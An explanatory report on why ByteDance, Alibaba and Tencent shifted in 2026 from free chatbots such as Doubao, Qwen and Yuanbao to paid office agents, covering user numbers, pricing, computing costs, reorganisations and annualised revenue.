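# Why ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent turned from free AI chatbots to selling AI to businesses in 2026

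## The three companies, their AI products and what was reported in summer 2026

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are three of China's largest internet companies, and each offers the public a free AI chatbot. In the summer of 2026 all three were putting more effort into AI that businesses pay for. The American news outlet Semafor reported the change on 31 July, writing that the companies were looking for profitable revenue after years of chasing market share, when Chinese tech firms had given away technology, shopping vouchers and even cash to attract users. ByteDance had just announced a reorganisation that brought its workplace software closer to its chatbot, Doubao. On 4 August Semafor added that Alibaba and Tencent were "bundling their models into workplace tools" and that a price war threatened margins.

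Both items are news briefs of a few paragraphs, and neither names the workplace tools. The relevant ones are ByteDance's Feishu, Alibaba's DingTalk and Tencent's WeCom, office apps in which a company's staff chat, write documents, hold meetings and approve requests. The turn to business customers began before the briefs were published. In mid-July, *AI work agents* (Cao, 2026) described Tencent and Alibaba showing AI products for companies at a conference in Shanghai, and Tencent had launched a business edition of one such product in early June.

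| | ByteDance | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main business | Short video (TikTok; Douyin in China) | Online shopping (Taobao, Tmall) | Messaging and games (WeChat) |
| Consumer chatbot | Doubao | Qwen | Yuanbao |
| Office app | Feishu (Lark abroad) | DingTalk | WeCom |
| Office agent | Doubao Work | Qwen Office | WorkBuddy |
| Cloud business | Volcano Engine | Alibaba Cloud | Tencent Cloud |

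Doubao and Qwen are the names of both the chatbots and the language models that run inside them. The Qwen chatbot also has an "office assistant" feature, which is a different product from Qwen Office.

### The chatbots

Doubao has by far the most users. TechNode's *QuestMobile China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026) reports that 382 million people used Doubao in May and 167 million used Qwen, according to the research firm QuestMobile. DeepSeek, from an independent Chinese AI company, came third with 130 million. Yuanbao was not in the top three. The three figures add up to far more than the 499 million people who used any AI-native app, so many people must use more than one. The average user opened these apps about 93 times in a month and spent 183 minutes in them, or roughly two minutes a visit, which looks more like asking quick questions than working.

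Doubao was free from its launch in 2023 until 24 June 2026, when ByteDance added a professional version at 68, 200 or 500 yuan a month (about $10, $30 and $75). This is probably the "tiered pricing system" in Semafor's first brief. 龙 noted in *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？* that the basic functions of Yuanbao and Qwen were still free at that point. Alibaba followed on 10 August with three paid tiers for the Qwen chatbot, at 19, 49 and 128 yuan a month, according to 林 (2026) in *千问推出办公助理付费服务*.

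Alibaba and ByteDance both kept the free versions of their apps. Qwen subscribers get from two to 20 times the free allowance for its office assistant. Doubao subscribers get at least five times the free allowance for features such as a work mode that operates the user's computer, fills in forms and builds spreadsheets. So even in their consumer apps, the companies had started to charge mainly for office work.

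### The office apps

Microsoft Teams is the nearest Western equivalent of a Chinese office app, but it has never won much of the Chinese market. *钉钉、飞书、企微无声「东渡」*, a contributed column in 钛媒体, cites QuestMobile figures for 2026 of about 200 million monthly users for DingTalk, 100 million for WeCom and 30 million for Feishu. These figures are only a rough guide, because the same column puts the three apps' combined coverage of the market at 92% in one place and lists market shares that sum to 75% in another.

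DingTalk has the widest range of users. Its free edition gives individuals and small teams chat, documents, meetings and simple databases, and larger organisations use the app for approvals and internal records. Alibaba is also connecting its shopping, payment and cloud services to it.

Feishu is smaller and serves a narrower range of customers. It keeps documents, tables, calendars, approvals and project plans in one system, and its early customers were mostly internet companies, electric-car makers and hardware firms. According to the column, seven in ten of China's 30 best-selling new energy car brands use it, as do all six of the country's listed tea-drink chains. Older industries have begun to join. Nanjing Iron and Steel announced in June 2026 that all its staff were on Feishu.

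WeCom focuses on communication with customers. A shop assistant or an insurance agent can use it to message customers on WeChat, the app that nearly everyone in China has, and to send them payment requests or small WeChat programs. IT168's *腾讯AI办公再进一步，企业微信与WorkBuddy 深度联合* (2026) reports that more than 14 million organisations use WeCom and that their staff serve 750 million WeChat users a day through it. The 750 million are customers, which is why the figure can be several times WeCom's own user base.

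Before agents arrived, office apps earned money as ordinary software as a service (SaaS), which runs on the seller's servers and which customers usually pay for by subscription. 市象's *Agent进公司，钉钉拿出四个新版本* (2026) describes how companies chose what to buy based on their number of employees and the features and capacity they needed, then paid separately for things like extra storage, bigger video meetings or an editing suite.

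Revenue from these products was modest for companies of this size. The column in 钛媒体 puts DingTalk's 2025 revenue at more than 4 billion yuan (about $600 million) and Feishu's at more than 3 billion, and gives no figure for WeCom. Dividing by monthly users gives about 20 yuan a year per DingTalk user and 100 yuan per Feishu user. The inputs are too rough for the exact ratio to mean much, but even allowing for a fair amount of error, DingTalk's much larger audience had not brought in proportionally more money.

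### The office agents

An agent is an AI program that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, whereas a chatbot only answers. An office agent is one sold for office work.

Tencent's WorkBuddy was the first of the three current products to reach the public, in March 2026. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 텐센트·알리바바·바이트댄스, AI 오피스 전면전…경쟁 핵심은 '모델' 아닌 '업무 진입점'*, reports that its monthly visits from desktop computers rose from about 8 million just after launch to 20.97 million in June. The enterprise edition came out on 5 June. IT168's *腾讯云发布WorkBuddy企业版与办公智能体套件，开创效率办公新范式* (2026), which reads much like a company announcement, describes agents that run in the cloud around the clock, projects that staff and agents share, and a control panel where administrators decide who may use which functions and monitor how much each department consumes. WorkBuddy also runs on non-Tencent models, including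 DeepSeek's. Since 14 October it has appeared in WeCom's contact list, so employees can send it a job as if messaging a colleague.

Alibaba's Qwen Office replaces three earlier agents, QoderWork, MuleRun and Wukong. It works on the user's computer, in the cloud and inside a company's shared workspace, and its first connection is to DingTalk's chat. 钟 (2026), in *阿里千问办公开启公测，整合三大Agent产品瞄准企业级市场*, gives the example of a senior lawyer who has it write the background report for a merger, then saves the procedure as a reusable "skill" that a new recruit can run to produce the same type of report.

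ByteDance's Doubao Work is in effect the office edition of Doubao. According to 财新网's *飞书上半年ARR增速创新高 字节跳动加大投资企业市场* (2026), Doubao Work is where users start tasks, Feishu is the shared workspace, and Volcano Engine supplies the models, computing power and developer tools. Doubao Work and Feishu use the same accounts.

Tencent was ahead when the other two regrouped. In June, its products received 53.8% of desktop visits to office agents, compared with 23.8% for ByteDance's and 15.2% for Alibaba's, according to 苗 (2026), in *独家丨阿里两个秘密小组与悟空重组，目标并不是WorkBuddy*. Those shares predate the launch of Qwen Office and Doubao Work, and nearly nine-tenths of ByteDance's visits went to TRAE, a tool for writing software. 徐 and 周 (2026), in *千问办公多端月活第一背后*, report that by October Qwen Office was in first place and office agents as a group had 193 million monthly users, by QuestMobile's count.

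### What a customer pays for

Suppose an employee has to write a report from the notes of a sales meeting. If she pastes the notes into a chatbot, she gets text back and does the rest herself. An office agent can take a single request, find the notes, open last month's sales figures, draft the report, add a chart and save the file where her team can edit it. IT168's *腾讯WorkBuddy企业版办公套件化升级* (2026) describes how Tencent's WorkBuddy can directly read meeting notes stored in Tencent Docs as background, so she doesn't have to gather the material first.

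At each step, the agent sends text to a language model and receives text back. Sellers measure this work in tokens, which are often a word or part of one. If the notes are 6,000 tokens long and the agent sends them to the model at five steps, the model processes 30,000 tokens, not counting the report. A chatbot answering one question about the same notes would process them once. Processing the same text repeatedly is the main reason an agent costs more to run.

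Her employer can buy the service in two ways. The usual one is by the seat, which is one employee's paid right to use the product. *腾讯系办公开始围着workbuddy转* (郑, 2026) gives the October price of WorkBuddy's enterprise edition as 198 yuan (about $30) per person per month, or 316 yuan for a higher version. The cheaper seat comes with 2,000 credits a month, and each task uses credits according to the model, the number of tokens and the complexity of the job.

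ByteDance charged the same 198 yuan a seat for its team plan, as did Alibaba when Qwen Office opened in August. Individuals could use Qwen Office for free or pay 78 or 158 yuan a month for more, while WorkBuddy's top personal plan cost 700. Since the autumn, Alibaba has also sold its agent as part of its office app, DingTalk, which now has four paid AI editions above the free one. All four include Qwen Office and a credit allowance that depends on the edition and the number of staff.

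The second way is through a model API, which gives a customer's own software access to a model. Here the employer's programmers would write their own meeting-report tool and have it send the notes to a Qwen or Doubao model, and the employer would pay for the tokens. The cloud divisions sell this access, which is known in the trade as model-as-a-service. The same customer can buy both kinds of product, and at ByteDance a single team has handled both kinds of sale since the end of July.

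When the companies talk about results, they use annualised revenue (ARR), which scales up sales from a short period to a full year. If the employer takes 1,000 seats at 198 yuan a month, the seller receives 198,000 yuan in the first month and can report ARR of about 2.4 million yuan, although it has not yet earned that amount. Companies choose different periods to scale up. In November Tencent said that WorkBuddy's annualised revenue had passed $500 million. Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026) reports that this figure was based on the latest seven days of sales, which would have brought in about $10 million. ByteDance reported annual recurring revenue from businesses of more than 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) for Doubao Work.

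The same announcements included the number of daily active users, meaning people who use a product on a given day, whether or not they pay. WorkBuddy had more than 10 million in early November and Doubao Work more than 8 million.

### The events of 2026 in order

The dates of the two July reorganisations are those given by 叶 (2026), in *阿里旗下三大Agent产品全面整合，“千问办公”开启公测 AI办公智能体入口之争打响*.

- **February:** Chinese technology companies give away cash and vouchers to attract chatbot users.
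- **March:** Tencent launches WorkBuddy.
- **5 June:** Tencent launches WorkBuddy's enterprise edition.
- **24 June:** ByteDance starts charging for heavier use of Doubao.
- **20 July:** Tencent moves the team behind QClaw, another of its agents, into the department that runs WorkBuddy.
- **30 July:** ByteDance divides the Feishu staff between the Doubao team and Volcano Engine.
- **3 August:** Alibaba opens Qwen Office for public testing.
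- **10 August:** Alibaba adds paid tiers to the Qwen chatbot.
- **25 August:** ByteDance launches Doubao Work.
- **23 September:** Alibaba announces DingTalk's four paid AI editions.
- **14 October:** Tencent connects WorkBuddy to WeCom.
- **18 November:** Tencent and ByteDance publish user and revenue figures for their office agents.

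## Why the companies turned from free chatbots to business customers

### One chatbot for everyone

In the first half of 2025, all three companies followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI had just raised money at a valuation of $300 billion, the highest of any AI start-up at the time, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. *腾讯、阿里、字节的AI办公大战* (高 and 赵, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet LatePost that relies heavily on unnamed insiders, describes managers who wanted a "super entrance", one general chatbot where people would start whatever they wanted to do online. ByteDance's leaders expected AI to overturn search first. Tencent's leaders were more interested in Perplexity, an American AI search product, than in tools for writing software.

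Coding looked like a niche, so the companies assigned few people to it. Tencent's coding tool, CodeBuddy, was a plug-in with a team of about ten, and ByteDance invested little in TRAE. Alibaba put more money into its own tool but took on custom work for clients and earned little from it. Meanwhile, Moonshot, a smaller Chinese AI company, stopped advertising its chatbot heavily and concentrated on models that could act as agents, partly because a start-up could not outspend the larger companies. Zhipu, another smaller Chinese company, moved towards coding, which had many potential customers with money to spend.

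The giants could afford to compete by spending heavily. KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead* cites data from the tracking firm AppGrowing that put Tencent's advertising spending on Yuanbao at nearly 6 billion yuan (about $840 million) by July 2025, after a steady rise from February. Late in the year, Alibaba began a big campaign for its Qwen app, which gained more than 30 million monthly users in 23 days.

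### The February 2026 giveaways

The companies then used holiday giveaways in February 2026, hoping to teach people to use a chatbot. Earlier giveaways had taught people to pay by phone, as Pekingnology (2026) recounts. In an earlier holiday season, Chinese payment apps had handed out cash in digital "red envelopes", the traditional New Year gift of money, and people had to set up mobile payments to collect it.

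Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) in cash through Yuanbao. Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan promoting Qwen, including on shopping vouchers worth 25 yuan each, enough for a coffee or a bowl of noodles, according to The Information. The resulting orders overwhelmed some takeaway shops (Michigan Public, 2026). ByteDance made the highest bid to partner with the Spring Festival Gala, state television's New Year show, and offered Doubao users 100,000 prizes, including humanoid robots and electric cars. Morgan Stanley estimated that promotional spending across all platforms, including Baidu's, would probably exceed 8 billion yuan, according to LongPort's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?*.

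The free chatbots attracted huge numbers of users. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026) reports peaks of 145 million daily active users for Doubao, 73.5 million for Qwen and 40.5 million for Yuanbao. 高 and 赵 say that Doubao passed 200 million, but they give no date or method, so it's hard to know why their figure is higher.

The other two chatbots have the same problem. Tencent's own count for Yuanbao was above 50 million. National Technology's *ByteDance’s Doubao tops Lunar New Year AI race* cites a peak of only 30 million for Qwen from AICPB, a website that tracks Chinese chatbots. Pan and Goh of Reuters wrote that AICPB also had Doubao passing 100 million on the day of the gala, about four times its level in early February. But AFP's *All-in on AI* (2026) had already credited Doubao with more than 100 million daily users two days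 before the gala, so AICPB's counts are probably too low. Doubao was well ahead according to all the sources.

After the holiday, daily use of Yuanbao and Qwen fell quickly, and Doubao's fell least. Monthly figures from the research firm Xsignal, which 杜 and 罗 (2026), in *AI App半年考*, published for the Beijing News, show how different the three outcomes were:

- **Qwen** rose from 72 million monthly users in January to 322 million in February, dropped to between 170 and 190 million, and was back above 200 million in June.
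- **Yuanbao** had 79 million in June, nearly 40% below its February peak.
- **Doubao** reached a record 528 million in June, nearly 60% more than in January.

(Xsignal counts Doubao's website as well as its app, which may be one reason its figure is so far above QuestMobile's 382 million.)

By these numbers, Alibaba's campaign was not an obvious failure. Qwen had about 130 million more monthly users in June than in January. If the 3 billion yuan campaign caused all of that growth, each extra user cost about 23 yuan. That is the most favourable estimate. 高 and 赵 put Alibaba's total budget for growing Qwen at around 10 billion yuan a quarter, which would raise the cost to about 77 yuan per extra user. Still, a company that could earn a modest amount from each user every year would recover that cost.

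In September the average Qwen user opened the app fewer than 20 times, compared with 38.7 times for Yuanbao and 72 for Doubao, according to QuestMobile figures in 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026). Alibaba had spent money to attract many occasional users who paid nothing. Doubao's users came back more than twice a day on average, which was expensive for a different reason.

### What the free answers cost

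The old way of building a Chinese internet business went roughly like this:

1. Pay to bring in users, through advertising or giveaways.
2. Serve them for almost nothing. Once an app exists, showing a video or a shop page to one more person costs very little.
3. Let users attract other users. A messaging app is more useful when your friends are on it, and a marketplace is more useful when it has more sellers.
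4. Sell advertising. The income grows with the audience while the cost of serving it hardly does, so a big enough audience eventually pays back the money spent on acquiring it.

A chatbot has a different cost structure because the company has to run a large model on expensive chips to answer each question. Twice as many questions need roughly twice as much computing. The heaviest users of a free chatbot are therefore the most expensive, while those of a video app are the most valuable because they see the most advertisements.

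Chatbot users also do less to attract other users. Having a relative on Doubao doesn't improve the answers a person gets. Tencent tried to create some of this attraction by placing Yuanbao in group chats with family and friends during the holiday, but Yuanbao still lost users afterwards. According to Yicai Global, each interaction costs real money, and chatbots have no comparable network effect to spread that cost.

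高 and 赵 report that after the holiday Doubao used tens of millions of yuan of computing power a day and brought in less than 1 million yuan a day. The cost excludes the data centres ByteDance built to train its models. ByteDance has not published either figure, but the gap is so large that Doubao would still have cost more to run than it earned even if the estimates were far off.

Estimating a cost per user from these figures requires two assumptions. "Tens of millions" could mean anything from 20 to 90 million yuan, and the number of daily users could be anything from Yicai Global's 145 million to LatePost's 200 million. The table combines these to give the widest range, with a middle case of 50 million yuan and 170 million users.

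| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost per day | 20 million yuan | 50 million yuan | 90 million yuan |
| Daily users | 200 million | 170 million | 145 million |
| Cost per daily user, per day | 0.10 yuan | 0.29 yuan | 0.62 yuan |
| Cost per daily user, per year | 37 yuan | 107 yuan | 227 yuan |
| Total cost per year | 7 billion yuan | 18 billion yuan | 33 billion yuan |

In the middle case, each daily user cost ByteDance about 0.29 yuan (4 US cents) a day and brought in about 0.006 yuan. ByteDance could afford these small amounts for a while, but costs were at least 20 times revenue even in the low case, and winning more users would have increased the loss. One ByteDance employee told 高 and 赵 that the spending was like a bottomless pit.

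Tencent's new AI products, which then included Yuanbao, also cost the company 8.8 billion yuan in operating profit in the first quarter.

### Claude Code and OpenClaw

While free chatbots were losing money in China, American companies had found paying customers for AI. By mid-2025 the coding tool Cursor had annualised revenue of more than $500 million. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, launched Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. Claude Code's annualised revenue had reached $1 billion by November 2025, about six months after launch, according to 高 and 赵.

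Programmers are unusually good customers for AI agents. Their time is expensive, so a tool that saves them a few hours a month can justify a high price. They can also check an agent's work by running the code. When customers pay by the token, the company earns more the longer an agent works, whereas extra use of a free chatbot only adds to costs.

The Chinese companies noticed quickly. Alibaba's management gave its coding team a deadline, and the team's leader gathered engineers from across the group for several months of closed development to build Qoder, which was meant to match Cursor. At Tencent, core members of the CodeBuddy team often worked until two or three in the morning. Tencent also made agents the top priority inside Yuanbao, but a new team was rebuilding the app at the same time and the project went badly.

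Demand for AI coding tools in China was far below the American level, and user numbers for these first products hardly grew. 高 and 赵 don't explain why. The companies soon went back to chasing the super entrance, which is why they spent so much on the New Year holiday only months after seeing an alternative in Claude Code.

In early 2026 OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, became a craze in China well beyond programmers. Gordon (2026), in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*, describes major tech companies holding workshops to help people install it and local governments subsidising "one-person companies", solo businesses built around AI agents. Beijing was more cautious and warned of security holes. In March Tencent launched ClawBot, a WeChat contact that let users give OpenClaw jobs, and business units across Tencent rushed out their own agents.

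The companies took the craze as a sign that agents could have a much larger market than coding. The planning and tool use that a model learns from writing software also help with documents and spreadsheets, and far more people work with those than write code.

CodeBuddy had not found many customers, but it gave Tencent most of what it needed to build WorkBuddy, an office agent, quickly. In mid-January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, a Claude agent for office work. A Tencent product manager and three colleagues built something similar over a weekend, using the technology behind CodeBuddy, and their boss opened it to the whole company that same evening. More than a thousand non-technical employees used it every day for nearly two months. When the OpenClaw craze arrived, Tencent released it to the public earlier than planned.

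Senior managers were changing their minds at about the same time. ByteDance executives visited Anthropic and other American companies after the holiday and, soon after returning, decided to shift AI resources from consumer products to business services. Tencent's chief executive, Ma Huateng, had already told colleagues in the second half of 2025 to take coding and agents more seriously, and in March the company committed to office agents. That same month, Alibaba put five AI units under its chief executive, Eddie Wu, in a group called Alibaba Token Hub, whose stated mission was to "create tokens, deliver tokens and apply tokens". 杜 and 罗 report that token revenue became one of Alibaba's core performance measures.

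One member of the Doubao team gave 高 and 赵 a simpler reason. OpenAI, which the employee called "the teacher", had turned towards office work and business customers, and the employee saw no reason not to follow.

That remark points to a weakness in the reasoning. In 2025 the companies had copied the most successful American AI company of the moment, and in 2026 they were doing it again. Claude Code's revenue was strong evidence that programmers, mostly outside China, would pay for a coding agent. The Chinese companies were instead betting on office agents for ordinary employees and their bosses, in a country where their own coding tools had sold poorly. OpenClaw showed that Chinese users were curious about agents, but because it was free, it didn't show how much companies would pay for one.

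Competition probably mattered too, although the companies have had less reason to talk about it. By the spring, ByteDance's Doubao was so far ahead that Tencent and Alibaba could expect to gain little from another round of giveaways, while no company had such a lead in office agents. ByteDance already led the consumer market, so it must have turned to businesses for a different reason, most likely the cost of computing power.

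### What the companies cut and what they kept

Spending on the consumer apps began to fall soon after the holiday. Tencent slowed its spending on new Yuanbao users, and ByteDance stopped advertising Doubao for a time. Alibaba cut its Qwen growth budget from around 10 billion yuan a quarter to around 10 billion yuan for the whole year.

Tencent made the deepest cuts. On 18 November its president, Martin Lau, told investors that Yuanbao had been less successful than the company first expected and that Tencent had sharply reduced its spending on it. TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026) adds that Tencent's goal for Yuanbao has shifted from adding users to improving what the app can do, and that Tencent also offers Yuanbao's new AI search service to other businesses.

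Tencent's accounts are consistent with this explanation. Its sales and marketing costs grew 44% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, 26% in the second and only 6% in the third, according to *小微日活3000万*, a commentator's notes on the investor call (卫夕指北, 2026). These figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how much it saved on Yuanbao. But growth slowed even though Tencent was advertising WorkBuddy heavily, including with ads that covered entire subway trains in Shenzhen and Shanghai.

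Tencent is still developing AI for consumers, and is building another assistant, Xiaowei, inside WeChat. *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Tencent began testing the voice-and-text assistant in June and planned a full launch for the third quarter. In November Tencent was still widening the test, and Xiaowei had 30 million daily users. That is about 2% of WeChat's 1.45 billion monthly users, but three times the number Tencent reported for WorkBuddy.

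Unlike Yuanbao, Xiaowei runs on a fairly small model and serves people who are already in WeChat, so Tencent doesn't have to pay to attract them. Lau expects that even if all 1.4 billion WeChat users had access, Xiaowei would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao did early in 2026. The small model also makes Xiaowei a weaker assistant. When an analyst compared it with Meta's Muse, Lau agreed that Xiaowei was less capable and said this was deliberate, because Tencent wants everyone to have a good-enough assistant first. Lau expects Xiaowei to match Muse in 12 to 18 months as computing becomes more efficient.

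Doubao also remains a mass product. Xsignal counted 529 million monthly users in July, the fifth month in a row above 500 million (杜 and 罗, 2026, *AI App月报*). Each user visited 6% less often in September than in June, but the market as a whole was still growing. *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026) reports that 85% more people used AI apps in June than a year before. Despite its cuts, Alibaba was putting Qwen into cars, phones and headphones.

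The companies turned only partly from consumers to businesses. They spent less on attracting users but kept their consumer products, and Tencent, at least, kept looking for a cheaper way to reach everyone.

### Could advertising or subscriptions still pay for a chatbot?

To cover its computing costs through advertising, Doubao would need to earn roughly 40% as much per user as Tencent earns across all the places where it sells advertisements. Tencent took in 43 billion yuan from marketing services, mostly advertising, in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 0.32 yuan a day for each of WeChat's monthly users, though some of the money came from Tencent's other apps. Doubao's middle-case cost is 50 million yuan a day, or 0.13 yuan for each of its 382 million monthly users, according to QuestMobile's user figure.

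That looks very hard if advertising income depends on people's time. The average Doubao user spent 132.5 minutes in the app in all of September, a little over two hours. The average Chinese internet user spends about 189 hours a month on phone apps, so Doubao gets roughly 1% of that time.

Time may be the wrong measure, though, because someone who asks a chatbot which washing machine to buy is worth much more to an advertiser than someone scrolling through videos. Search engines can earn a lot from short visits for the same reason. Tencent is pursuing a version of this idea with Xiaowei, and plans to charge merchants and service providers a fee when Xiaowei connects a user with them, for example by ordering a coffee through a shop's program inside WeChat. Lau said that adding 10% or 20% to WeChat's existing revenue, which runs to hundreds of billions of yuan a year, would be very substantial,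 and that Tencent should have a clear view of this within 6 to 12 months. As of November, the fee was still a plan, with no published revenue.

Falling costs help as well. Tencent's Hy4 Flash model is 95% cheaper than the full Hy4. If ByteDance could cut the cost of running Doubao by four-fifths without people using it more, it would need less than a tenth of Tencent's advertising income per user. But people will probably use it more, because chatbots are taking on research, coding and other long jobs. Advertising could plausibly pay for quick answers from a small model within a few years, but it is much less likely to pay for free agents.

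At Doubao's lowest subscription price of 68 yuan a month, ByteDance would need about 22 million subscribers, or roughly 6% of Doubao's monthly users, to cover 50 million yuan a day. It would need more than that because subscribers get larger allowances and cost more to serve. 高 and 赵 put the number of paying users after the June launch in the low hundreds of thousands, which ByteDance says is far from the true figure. Even ten times their estimate would fall well short of 22 million.

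Moonshot's experience is more encouraging, and shows that some Chinese consumers will pay for a model they think is good enough. Monthly users of its chatbot, Kimi, rose 62% in July after the company released a strong new model, K3. So many requests came in that on 19 July Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions and reserved its computing power for existing subscribers.

Moonshot had to turn paying customers away because it had run out of computing power, and the bigger companies face a milder shortage. US export controls limit their access to the best chips. While computing power is scarce, a free answer costs a company not only electricity and hardware but also the revenue it could have earned by using the same chips for a paying customer. In November Ma Huateng said that Tencent would allocate more of its computing power to selling model access and renting out chips.

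## ByteDance's case: combine the chatbot, the office app and the cloud sales team

No Chinese company was giving away more chatbot answers than ByteDance, which also had a fast-growing office app, Feishu, and the country's biggest business selling access to AI models. It ran the three separately until 30 July 2026, when its chief executive, Liang Rubo, told all staff by email that Feishu would no longer be a separate unit. Feishu's product developers would join the team behind the chatbot, Doubao, and its salespeople would join the cloud business, Volcano Engine.

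### Liang's argument

Liang explained the thinking in a speech at Feishu's annual conference on 15 September. Liang said agents had become good enough for real work around the end of 2025, but to do much they have to work with people, the documents and tools people use, and other agents. Their results also depend heavily on the model inside them. According to Yicai's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*, Liang concluded that agents, models and the shared workspace must be closely integrated. ByteDance had a separate team for each, so it combined the teams.

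Suppose an employee asks an AI agent for a report on a sales meeting. If the agent isn't connected to her company's office app, she has to find and upload the notes and sales figures herself. If it is connected but ignores access permissions, it could put confidential figures into a report that the whole team reads. Even with the right connection and permissions, a weak model may misread the figures. Any of these faults spoils the job, which is a reason to want one organisation that can fix them all.

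Liang also told the audience that companies would have to change how they work, because buying a single AI tool would not be enough, according to 钛媒体's *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：豆包、飞书与火山引擎整合后，将加大企业市场投入* (2026). 智东西's *阿里字节腾讯，为AI办公拼了* (2026) reports his prediction that office software will become a new type of work platform with agents at its centre.

In the speech, Liang counted four great waves in computing (PCs, the web, mobile phones and AI), about 15 to 20 years apart. 华尔街见闻's *字节AI办公大重组* (2026) adds that Liang pointed to Microsoft, whose office software benefited from each change, from Office to Office 365 to Teams, and held its position even better than operating systems did.

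The comparison with Microsoft makes Feishu look stronger than it is. Microsoft already had the leading office software when it launched Office 365 and Teams, whereas Feishu has about 30 million monthly users and Alibaba's DingTalk has 200 million. If office software tends to keep its position when technology changes, that helps Alibaba more than ByteDance.

The main argument also has a gap, because close integration doesn't require one company to own every part. *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* (吕, 2026) reports that by 18 November ByteDance was letting Doubao customers choose models from other Chinese companies, including Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. So even ByteDance seems to accept that one company's agent can run on another's model. Liang's case is stronger for joining the agent to the workspace, where the connection involves file formats, permissions and the customer's org chart.

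### How ByteDance divided Feishu

杨 (2026), in *字节跳动To B战略升级*, sets out the new reporting lines:

- **Product:** Feishu's product team and Doubao's merged into a new Doubao product team under Zhao Qi, who already ran Doubao. Xie Xin, the head of Feishu, now reports to Zhao.
- **Sales, marketing and customer service:** Feishu's staff joined their counterparts at Volcano Engine in a new organisation, the Creativity Service Platform, under Volcano Engine's head, Tan Dai. It sells both model access and subscription software. Feishu's head of sales and its head of strategy and marketing report to Tan.

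Feishu's existing products and services were to remain unchanged. In late August ByteDance also moved the teams behind TRAE and Coze, a platform for building agents, towards Doubao. ByteDance told Caixin that it did this to coordinate product and technical resources better (*ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao*, 2026).

Feishu had been losing standing inside ByteDance for years. 奇点湃's *飞书走出字节核心圈* (2026) traces the decline from 2021, when Feishu became one of six main business units and Xie reported directly to Liang. Feishu cut more than 1,000 jobs in late 2022. In March 2023 Liang told employees that ByteDance put at least as much research and development money into Feishu and Volcano Engine as into Douyin and TikTok, and that the return was not very good. Liang added that ByteDance had to serve businesses well if it was to be a good technology company. In 2024 Feishu announced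 that it would cut about a fifth of its roughly 5,000 staff. By September 2025 its head of product was reporting informally to Zhao.

So the arrival of usable agents was probably not the only reason for the split. But ByteDance was not rescuing a failing product. *年化收入超30亿的飞书，成了豆包和火山的“小弟”* (丁, 2026) cites figures from the magazine Caijing that put Feishu's annualised revenue above 3 billion yuan (about $450 million) in 2025 and its growth above 100% in the second quarter of 2026. Feishu still lost money because of computing and marketing costs.

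Some of that growth was luck. When the OpenClaw craze began, Feishu was the only Chinese messaging platform the agent supported, according to Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China’s AI Race* (2026), and its user base surged. The surge also gave ByteDance a real example of Liang's argument, since people were choosing an office app because an agent worked in it.

### What each team was meant to gain

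Doubao began as a chatbot and was weak at long office tasks, especially those that several people share. 字母榜's *吞并飞书，豆包成“豆办”* (2026) argues that Feishu's experience could fill this gap and take Doubao from light personal use into companies. A month earlier, ByteDance had linked Doubao and Feishu accounts and let Doubao users add Feishu contacts. A merged team could also stop building the same features twice.

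For Feishu, the attraction was closer access to ByteDance's models and Doubao's far larger audience. In return, it quickly gave up a lot of its independence. Xie admitted to staff that the change had come in a hurry, and most of them learned of it at about the same time as the public, according to 高 and 赵.

Volcano Engine got Feishu's customers and the salespeople who knew them. It could sell those customers Feishu seats as well as model access, and every task their office staff gave an agent would add to their token use. 字母榜 also describes customers having a poor experience because several ByteDance sales teams approached them separately.

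For its first few months, the single sales team still worked mostly as two. ByteDance began combining the two sales systems only in the second half of November, according to 晚点LatePost's *字节阿里腾讯要为AI办公打10亿元广告，一线销售还在等订单* (2026). Until then, staff from both sides could visit a customer together, but each side counted its own sales. A Volcano Engine salesperson said that seats for TRAE, Doubao Work and similar products made up 10% of the team's performance targets, compared with 40% for models. If this one person's account is right, salespeople who are short of time have reason to sell models first.

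### The $4 billion in AI revenue

Alongside the reorganisation, ByteDance disclosed for the first time that its large-model business had annualised revenue of about $4 billion (27 billion yuan). *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, calls this the largest figure any Chinese company had publicly claimed. It is based on average consumption in July, which implies sales of roughly $330 million that month.

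A "large-model business" could include model API sales, Doubao subscriptions and AI features in office software. ByteDance has not published the revenue split. 野生编辑部's *豆包40亿美金ARR，照样得面临终极叙事* (2026) estimates that about 90% of the revenue comes from business customers, mostly through Volcano Engine's model sales and Seedance, ByteDance's video-generation model.

That estimate looks reasonable. If 300,000 people paid for Doubao at 68 yuan a month, they would bring in about 245 million yuan a year, less than 1% of the total. Even if all of them had the 500-yuan plan, their share would be under 7%. Doubling Feishu's entire 2025 figure to allow for growth in office software gives about 6 billion yuan, or 22% of the total, and much of that would be ordinary subscriptions without AI. Most of the rest has to be model access.

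The $4 billion figure therefore does not measure sales of office agents. ByteDance launched Doubao Work on 25 August, after the month on which the figure is based. Some Feishu customers were testing a business edition of Doubao in July, but this probably added little. In November, ByteDance reported annualised revenue of more than 2 billion yuan for Doubao Work, only about 7% of the $4 billion.

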